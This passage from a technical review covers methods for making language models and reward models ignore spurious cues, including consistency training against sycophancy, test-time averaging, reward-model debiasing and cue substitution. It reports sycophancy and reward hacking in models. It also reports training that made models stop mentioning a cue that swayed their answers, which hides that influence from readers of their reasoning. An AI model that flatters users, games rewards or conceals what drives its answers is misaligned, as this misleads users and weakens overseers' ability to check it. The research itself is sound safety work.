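BCT and ACT performed about equally well, but they seemed to change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, and ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss. The test used new questions with the same kind of cue as in training, so it does not show whether either method helps with other kinds of cue.

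Using the model's own responses as training targets mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90% to 66%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

Both methods rely on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but amplified sycophancy. One proposed reason is that sycophantic answers were already more uniform. Answers from a small and a large model diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

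### Learning from the model's own cued responses

BCT trains the model to imitate a fixed set of responses. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead have the model answer the cued prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, given the clean prompt, computes the probability of each token in that answer. Training then discourages tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability with the cue than the frozen copy does without it.

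Across three models, this method reduced the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. This method also largely avoided the loss of general ability that BCT sometimes caused. The test questions were new, but the cue was again the same as in training.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found a different problem with imitating clean responses. These responses never mention the cue, so BCT also teaches the model not to mention it. On questions where the cue had switched the model's answer, the model mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, which makes the cue's influence harder to detect from the written reasoning. A control model trained only on clean prompts did not show this drop.

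Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), considers only how often the model gives the cued answer. It samples many responses and rewards each with

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where p is the rate of cued answers with the cue, p_ref is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that gives the cued answer earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns +0.14. Once the rates match, both earn zero. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue, and RMCT largely preserved such mentions.

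Imran and colleagues trained two models to resist arguments for wrong options and tested them on a much harder exam. In Llama 3.1 8B, BCT and RMCT reduced the average effect of five untrained cues about equally. In GPT-OSS-20B, RMCT reduced it but BCT did not, mainly because of cue substitution. The BCT model relied less on the trained cue but followed planted answers more often than before training.

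RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses to each question. In principle, RMCT can work without a clean prompt, by pulling the rates for several versions of a question towards their average. This might help with option order, though the experiments always used a clean prompt.

### Correct suggestions lose influence too

Most evaluations of consistency training use only wrong suggestions. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used both right and wrong suggestions to compare four methods (BCT, ACT, RMCT, and a version that matches the model's attention patterns). They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 questions, with a suggested answer at the start of each prompt, and asked for the answer letter without reasoning.

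The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on new questions that it got right without a cue. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in how often a cue made it switch to the wrong answer.

| Method | Trained cue | Five untrained cues |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | −20.4 | 0.0 |
| ACT | −31.8 | −9.5 |
| Attention patterns | −28.0 | −7.3 |
| RMCT | −51.3 | −23.3 |

Unlike in Chua and colleagues' experiments, BCT did not transfer at all here. The smaller model, the direct answers or the fixed position of the cue may explain the difference, so the 37% reduction is not a general estimate of how well BCT transfers.

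Gupta and colleagues then took questions that each model got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, the two kinds had lost about the same amount of influence, differing by at most 7 points for any method. All four training objectives reward this, since a model minimises them by ignoring the cue. Whether ignoring the cue is a fault depends on its source, because an expert's opinion might deserve some weight and a random hint does not.

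How well training removed a cue's effect also depended on the cue's position, even among cues that Llama had originally followed at similar rates. For these cues, ACT removed 82% of the effect when the cue came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Varying the cue's position during BCT made the training work for cues at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the start.

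Transfer may occur partly because different cues affect the answer through the same parts of a model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) identified a small group of attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer, even before instruction training. Weakening this shared route could reduce the effect of several cues at once, but consistency training did not remove it. When Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values without the cue, they corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers.

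Using correct labels did not make BCT more selective. In one variant, Gupta and colleagues kept the model's correct answers as targets, corrected its wrong answers when the cue was right, and dropped the other examples. This preserved more of the influence of both correct and wrong cues.

Reinforcement learning may work better than bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trains models on cues that are right half the time and rewards correct answers whether the cue is right or wrong. In Qwen3-4B, this improved a measure of robustness to wrong claims of authority from 37.5% to 50.8%. Correct expert endorsements also helped more, raising accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 points after. This evidence comes from one small model, and the method requires correct labels, which BCT does not.

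### Averaging over edited inputs

Researchers can also make answers independent of a cue without changing the model. In counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA), introduced by Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, an editor makes one version of each test input for every possible value of the cue. The method then averages the model's predictions:

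f(x) = Σ_s w_s M(x_s)

Here x_s is the input with cue value s, M(x_s) is the model's probability for label 1, and the weights w_s sum to one. The same method can handle option order by averaging over different orders of the options.

The mathematics relies on the assumption behind product of experts, that content and cue are independent given the label. By Bayes' rule, the odds of label 1 given both are then the odds given the content multiplied by P(s | y = 1)/P(s | y = 0). Taking logarithms separates the model's log-odds into a content term and a cue term:

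logit M(x_s) = logit f*(x) + λ(s),  λ(s) = log [P(s | y = 1)/P(s | y = 0)]

The function logit p = log(p/(1 − p)) converts a probability to log-odds, and f*(x) is the probability based on content alone. The equation also requires that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the edits change only the cue.

In one experiment, models judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each prompt ended with a user saying that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the training data, "incorrect" accompanied 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones. Each of the other two statements accompanied 2.5% of the wrong solutions and 47.5% of the right ones. The cue term λ is therefore log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 for "incorrect" and log(0.475/0.025) = +2.94 for each of the others. The table shows the equation's predictions for three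 solutions.

| Probability from content alone | With "correct" or "unsure" | With "incorrect" | Equal-weight average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.77 |

The average is Σ_s w_s σ(logit f*(x) + λ(s)), where σ is the inverse of the logit. Every term rises with f*(x), so the averages rank the solutions correctly for any fixed weights. But they are not calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities don't match actual frequencies. For example, 0.10 becomes 0.45. Using only the "unsure" version would not solve this, because "unsure" is a strong sign of a correct solution in this training data.

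The ideal weight for each version is P(s | content), the probability that a training input with this content has that version's cue value. For the last solution in the table, the weights are 0.43 for "correct", 0.43 for "unsure" and 0.14 for "incorrect", which give the required average of 0.90. People who use a model rarely have its training data, so Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each version of the text. Their combined method, Select-CTTA, uses these estimates if they pass three checks on unlabelled test data, and equal weights otherwise.

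Six language models were fine-tuned, then tested on data that reversed the link between opinion and label seen in training. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing yields 0.5. All-token training teaches the model to predict the whole text, while completion-only training teaches it to predict only the answer.

| Method | All-token training | Completion-only training |
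|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Estimated weights | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Training on balanced data, no edits | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Without edits, the models nearly always scored incorrect solutions above correct ones. Under all-token training, Select-CTTA did slightly better than training on balanced data, in which the opinion does not predict the label. Matton and colleagues suggest that the estimated weights contain extra information about the label, because the model assigns a text higher probability when the opinion in it fits the solution. But balanced data worked much better with completion-only training, reaching an AUROC of 0.79, the highest in the comparison.

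Averaging can stop a model from using the cue, but it can't teach the model what it failed to learn about the content. This may be why equal weights reached only 0.68 under completion-only training. When "incorrect" accompanied only 75% of the wrong solutions in training, equal weights reached 0.80, about the same as balanced data.

Removing the cue lowers performance when the cue is still reliable. When the test data had the same link between opinion and label as the training data, the all-token models scored 0.96 without edits and 0.73 with Select-CTTA. For models without fine-tuning, Select-CTTA raised AUROC from 0.11 to 0.61 on the test where that link was reversed.

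CTTA works only when both the cue and its possible values are known. BCT also starts from a known cue, but its training can sometimes help with other cues, whereas CTTA's averaging affects only what the editor changes. Replacing a sentence of opinion is easy, but the edits were harder in a second experiment, which used short biographies to distinguish attorneys from paralegals. Claude Opus had to change every sign of a person's gender, and Claude Sonnet checked the result. Any sign that both models missed would remain in every version and could still influence the average.

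## Counterfactual pairs for reward models

A reward model scores replies to a prompt. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that it scores highly, or use it to pick the best of several replies, so a cue that raises the score can become common in the chatbot's replies. Language models can rewrite a reply to make it longer, tidier or more flattering, and researchers use such rewrites to measure and reduce reward models' reliance on these cues.

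### How preferences become cues

Reward models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt x, where an annotator has chosen one reply and rejected the other. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that annotators prefer reply y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

For a prompt x with a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here r is the reward model's score, and σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that y⁺ is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model can lower this loss by giving higher scores to replies with any feature that is more common in chosen replies.

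Several surface features fit this description. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures indicating that annotators chose the longer reply in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used dataset, and found that when only one reply was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Flattery can also become a cue. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotators may favour flattering replies without meaning to, and that collecting more data does not correct this.

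A reward model can turn a mild preference in its training data into a strict rule. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the longer reply scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the shorter one. A model that learns this difference matches the data exactly, but it ranks the longer reply first every time.

### Rewriting replies to change one feature

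Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five cues: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each cue. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the cue, and then rewrote that version to weaken the cue. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because rewriting can also change a text in unintended ways.

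The edits still change more than one feature. The paper's example of added length takes a short sentence about the benefits of exercise and adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, so the longer version also contains more information and jargon.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which reply was better. For vagueness, the judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language research. The paper uses two measures:

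- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the reply with the stronger cue.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from that of the human majority.

The ideal skew is the human rate, which need not be 50%, since people may have good reasons to prefer a list. Miscalibration is at least as large as the gap between the model's skew and the human one. Four reward models trained on Skywork preferred the longer reply in 60.1% of pairs on average, compared with 33.7% for people, so they disagreed with people on an average of at least 26% of the pairs. Models and people can also disagree often when their skews are similar, as they did on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

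### Adding the cue to rejected replies

To retrain the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither reply showed the cue. They kept the chosen reply and had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected one. Retraining on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per cue lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

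| Cue | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for all of the average improvement in miscalibration. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so reducing these preferences moved the models away from human preferences. Both increases and the improvement for length are small enough to be due to chance.

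The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the cue appears only in rejected replies, so a model can lower its loss by penalising the cue instead of ignoring it. Chua and colleagues avoided a similar problem in consistency training by making their cue point to a random option. Adding the cue to the chosen reply in half of the new pairs would serve the same purpose.

Treating several cues together worked almost as well as treating them separately. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. Skew for jargon dropped from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%, but skew for length fell only to 45.2%. This experiment left out structure and sycophancy, the two cues for which retraining had not helped.

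GPT-4o made the training and test edits with the same kind of instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle cues that occur naturally or are worded differently. However, the models could not succeed just by penalising GPT-4o's rewriting style, because both replies in each test pair were rewrites.

Two later papers extend this approach. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to suggest which behaviours a reward model favours. They test each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one setting, 32% of suggestions passed both tests before the explaining model was trained on such results, and 48% passed afterwards. They then add behaviours that seem unrelated to quality to rejected replies and retrain the reward model, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. *DynaCF*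 (2026) instead edits the chosen reply, by shortening it or simplifying its formatting, and weights each pair in training according to how sensitive the reward model is to the edit.

### Tied pairs for cues that nobody has named

Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, requires a list of qualities that should matter, but no list of cues. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe how it works:

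1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that a good reply to the question needs, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites replies to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method takes pairs of replies, both original and rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither reply answers this question, so the pair counts as a tie.
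4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The second step makes the model sensitive to quality, and the third is meant to make it ignore everything else. If a rewrite that improves accuracy also makes a reply longer, the model sees the same difference in length again in a tied pair, where it should have no effect. For a tied pair with score difference Δ, the loss is

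−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero. (The paper prints this term with an extra minus sign, apparently by mistake.)

The table shows the percentage accuracy of reward models that are built on Gemma 2 9B and compare two replies directly. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that also uses replies to unrelated questions. reWordBench alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding "and true is true", a phrase from the NLI challenge sets.

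| Training | Data like the training set | RewardBench | Safety part | Reasoning part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |
| Crome with a weaker editor | – | 85.2 | 83.5 | 91.1 | 67.9 |

Crome did much better than RRM on both benchmarks, with little loss on data like the training set. In the Bradley–Terry version, which scores each reply separately, Crome led RRM by only 2 points on RewardBench and did worse on the difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

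Srivastava and colleagues also varied the tied pairs. Crome did worse without tied pairs than with any kind they tried. Pairs attached to unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from pairs in which the language model rewrites the worse reply to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse reply's style. Plain paraphrases also helped. These results support the idea that a reward model needs examples of what to ignore as well as of quality.

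The benchmark gains may not come entirely from reduced reliance on shortcuts. When the open model Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini as the editor, Crome's lead over RRM fell by about half on RewardBench and by more than half on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge, but the drop suggests that this knowledge contributes a good deal. Training on the tied pairs may also fail to remove length bias, because a model could learn to give all irrelevant replies the same low score and still favour length among relevant ones.

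### Length corrections that go too far

RM-Bench can show whether a correction has gone too far. It contains correct and incorrect replies in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct reply has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, the styles match in the Normal part, and the incorrect reply is more elaborate in the Hard part. If style did not affect the scores, accuracy would be about the same in all three parts.

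*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares corrections that need no retraining. One, length regression, estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that effect. The paper's own method finds neurons whose activity correlates with any of five style cues and sets them to their median values. Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead retrained a model after reweighting the existing preference pairs. They estimated how each training pair affects the loss on each part of RM-Bench, then chose weights that would make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard.

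| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B), none | 87 | 71 | 46 |
| – length regression | 70 | 70 | 67 |
| – fixed neurons | 86 | 72 | 48 |
| FsfairX (7B), none | 88 | 76 | 50 |
| – length regression | 60 | 74 | 80 |
| – fixed neurons | 89 | 76 | 49 |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 88 | 71 | 42 |
| – reweighted pairs | 74 | 69 | 57 |

Length regression almost removed the effect of style in GRM but reversed it in FsfairX, which then scored 20 points higher when the correct reply was plainer. Fixing neurons avoided this reversal mainly because it changed so little. Reweighting gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, as expected if it weakened the preference for style, but the weights were based on RM-Bench itself, so this is not an independent test. None of the corrections changed accuracy on Normal by more than about 2 points, so they mostly changed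 how much style influenced the models, not how the models judged content.

Overcorrection also does harm when a question needs a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work on balancing the training data by length and on separating length from quality in the model's output. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer reply.

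A penalty on differences in score carries the same risk. Wang, Zhao and colleagues sort replies into groups by length and penalise the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across the groups. If longer replies are better on average, making the distributions equal would remove that difference in quality from the scores. A second version of their method reduces this risk by applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected replies.

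Some widely used reward models already penalise length, at least in maths. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, and then with a verbose version of the correct one, about 2.8 times as long. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model preferred the correct solution. The last column gives the result after Fein and colleagues removed the length cue from the model's representations.

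| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the usual bias towards long replies. The other four are biased against them, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to discourage verbosity. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models scored longer maths answers lower. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the verbose solutions, so some may contain new errors that deserved a lower score. The bias may also be specific to maths, because on RewardBench 2, which covers more kinds of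 question, all four newer models tended to score longer replies higher.

### Projecting a cue out of the representations

Fein and colleagues remove a cue with a simpler relative of the linear erasure used on classifiers. They take the reward model's final vector h for many replies with the cue and many without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the cue's direction p. They then subtract the part of every vector that lies along it:

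h_null = h − (pᵀh)p

If the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, r = wᵀh, the new score is r − (pᵀh)(wᵀp). The factor wᵀp is positive if the model rewards the cue and negative if the model penalises it, so the subtraction cancels the effect in both cases. The same procedure could therefore correct both DeBERTa's bias towards long solutions and the newer models' bias against them. After this correction, DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about chance, which suggests that it had relied almost entirely on length for this task.

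The method also worked well for expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and projection almost eliminated this penalty. The models' scores still depended on correctness. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got right, it preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the uncertain one 99.7% of the time before projection and 65.4% after. On questions it got wrong, the rate fell from 98.6% to 33.7%.

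The position cue was the place of the correct answer in a list of options. Projection greatly reduced DeBERTa's bias and modestly reduced that of two other models on some multiple-choice datasets, but it had little effect on the remaining two.

Removing the length, position and uncertainty biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems. Correcting for length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all the gain came from DeBERTa. The four newer models each changed by 0.2 points or less.

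Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the five reward models favoured a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues projected out the direction that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing. On one set of reasoning tasks, this lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, agreement with wrong suggestions on maths questions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

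This is probably because the models represent both kinds of agreement similarly. A linear classifier trained on the models' vectors to tell the two apart reached an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.77, where chance is 0.5. No single direction therefore represents agreeing with a mistaken user. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in consistency training, which reduced the influence of correct and incorrect suggestions by about the same amount. Fein and colleagues add that cues can correlate with quality and with each other, so removing one cue may shift the bias to another, including in chatbots trained on the corrected scores.

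They also classify sensitivity to model style as too complex for this method, but the evidence is weaker. They measured whether scores rise when a reply is more predictable to one language model than to others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Fein and colleagues do not report how projection changes these correlations. A linear classifier detected style with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62. For length, which they count as a simple cue, the AUROC after removal was between 0.51 and 0.77, so projection might work for style too.

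## When removing one cue shifts reliance to another

After consistency training, GPT-OSS-20B relied less on the cue targeted in training but followed planted answers more often. This is cue substitution, which can happen through refitting or optimisation. In refitting, a model learns new weights without the targeted cue and partly replaces it with a correlated one. In optimisation, researchers correct a reward model for one cue, and a chatbot trained on the corrected scores starts to show more of another.

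### Refitting and optimisation

Suppose a linear model predicts quality ratings from several features, including two cues that each have a standard deviation of 1. The cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the other features, and each has a weight of 0.3. If someone deletes the first cue and refits the model, the weight on the second rises to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, because the second cue now also predicts part of what the first did.

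The optimisation route involves no refitting. Suppose a reward model's score includes both cues with a weight of 0.3, and researchers subtract the first. The corrected score still gives the second cue a weight of 0.3, but a chatbot trained on it will write different replies. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result gives each reply y to a prompt x the probability

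π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

*Reward Bias Substitution* analyzes the case where the features of the starting model's replies are normally distributed. A score with weights a and b on the two cues raises the average level of the second cue by (b + ρa)/β, where ρ is the correlation between the cues in those replies. Removing the first cue from the score changes the rise to b/β, a difference of −ρa/β. The table compares the two routes for a = b = 0.3 and β = 1.

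| Correlation between the cues | Refitting: weight on the second cue | Optimisation: rise in the second cue |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.45 → 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.30 |

When the score rewards both cues, refitting therefore increases reliance on the second cue if the two are positively correlated, whereas optimisation increases the second cue's level if they are negatively correlated. Length and confidence could be negatively correlated, for example, because hedging makes a reply longer and less confident.

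The change −ρa/β does not depend on b, so the second cue would change by the same amount even if the reward model gave it no weight. In this simple case, the change is a side effect of the chatbot writing different replies, not the result of a search for a new cue to exploit.

Many training set-ups also divide rewards by their standard deviation, which makes each cue's weight depend more directly on the other cues. If a score consists only of two uncorrelated cues with weights of 0.3, its standard deviation is 0.42, and the division raises each weight to 0.71. Removing the first cue lowers the standard deviation to 0.3, which raises the second cue's weight to 1.

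### Early evidence from image models

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that can use more than one shortcut, and named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reducing reliance on a labelled shortcut increased reliance on an unlabelled one, compared with ordinary training. The models did improve on images with neither shortcut, so testing only on those images would have missed the problem.

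The evidence for text classifiers is less complete. Counterfactually augmented data strengthened the negation cue in NLI, and training BERT against a hypothesis-only model slightly lowered its HANS score, but neither result clearly showed reliance moving from one cue to another. Later work gives a more formal account for reward models.

### Six outcomes of correcting one cue

*Reward Bias Substitution* defines a single-axis mitigation as a change to a reward model that brings its linear reliance on one chosen feature closer to zero. Linear reliance is the feature's weight in the best linear approximation of the score on a fixed set of replies, called the audit set. For a vector of features Φ and a score r, the weights are

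g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr].

The standard correction subtracts g_iφ_i from the score, where φ_i is the targeted feature and g_i is its weight. On the audit set, this makes the feature's weight exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The correction will therefore always appear to succeed when the targeted cue is checked on the same audit set.

To see what the correction did, the paper compares a chatbot trained on the original scores with one trained on the corrected scores. It measures how the true quality of the replies and the average level of every other spurious feature differ between the two. A feature is spurious if it doesn't help predict true quality once the other features are known.

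| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

These categories count a change in either direction. If a length correction also made a chatbot flatter its users less, and flattery were spurious, the paper would classify this improvement as contamination. "Substitution" in this taxonomy is therefore broader than cue substitution, which requires reliance on the other cue to rise. The taxonomy is also narrower in one way, because it leaves out shifts towards cues that aren't spurious. Length may be such a cue, since it often carries some real information about quality.

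The outcome can also depend on the audit set used to design the correction. In one simulation, shifting the targeted feature's average in that set from 0 to −1.5 changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success, because it reversed the sign of the estimated reliance.

### Why scores on a fixed audit set are not enough

According to the paper's main theorem, no score calculated on a fixed audit set can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every reply in the set.

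The proof varies only the starting model and holds the audit set, the reward model, the correction and β fixed. Replies have three normally distributed features: the targeted cue, another cue and true quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes the targeted cue. The table shows four starting models, with β = 1. The paper allows a range of small values for the 0.1 in the third row.

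| Outcome | Correlation of targeted and other cue | Correlation of targeted cue and quality | Change in other cue | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The correlations in the table describe the starting models' replies, not the audit set, so every score on the audit set is identical in all four cases even though the trained chatbots differ. In the paper's example of harmful substitution, the other cue becomes less common. The proof does not depend on this decrease, because changing the correlation between the cues from 0.5 to −0.5 makes the other cue more common without affecting the changes in quality.

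The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal solution for single replies, that scores are bounded, and that no feature duplicates another. The normal distributions and linear scores only simplify the calculation, but the proof requires the audit set to differ from the starting model's own replies. If researchers audit those replies instead and know β, they can reweight the replies to estimate the effect of training. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours replies that the starting model rarely writes.

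The theorem shows that scores on a fixed audit set can fail, not that they usually do. The paper cites *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which compared ten reward models. Their accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with results when they were used to pick the best of several replies, and at 0.61 with results when they were used for training. Benchmark accuracy therefore helped predict these results but left a good deal of uncertainty.

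Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training as much as doubling β. A correction usually changes this scale, so it can alter a chatbot's behaviour without changing the ranking of any reply.

A second theorem is that comparing replies from the chatbots trained before and after the correction is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This is true almost by definition, since that comparison defines the outcomes. The comparison requires knowing the replies' true quality and which features are spurious, and in practice researchers can only approximate both.

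### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the reply. The researchers trained four models for each of three values of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
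|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |

The model answered open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The penalty shortened replies as intended and left accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions unchanged. But with the strongest penalty, the model got many more open-ended questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems.

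The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the difference between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the additional 19 points and higher confidence for 4.

The researchers classify this as harmful substitution of confidence for length. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to prefer confident replies. However, they did not test whether this reward model preferred higher stated confidence in these replies, and their explanation does not account for the drop in accuracy. The experiment is stronger evidence that a length penalty can cause hidden harm than that reliance moved from length to confidence. It used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Results also varied considerably between runs, and the 95%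 interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty was 29% to 52%.

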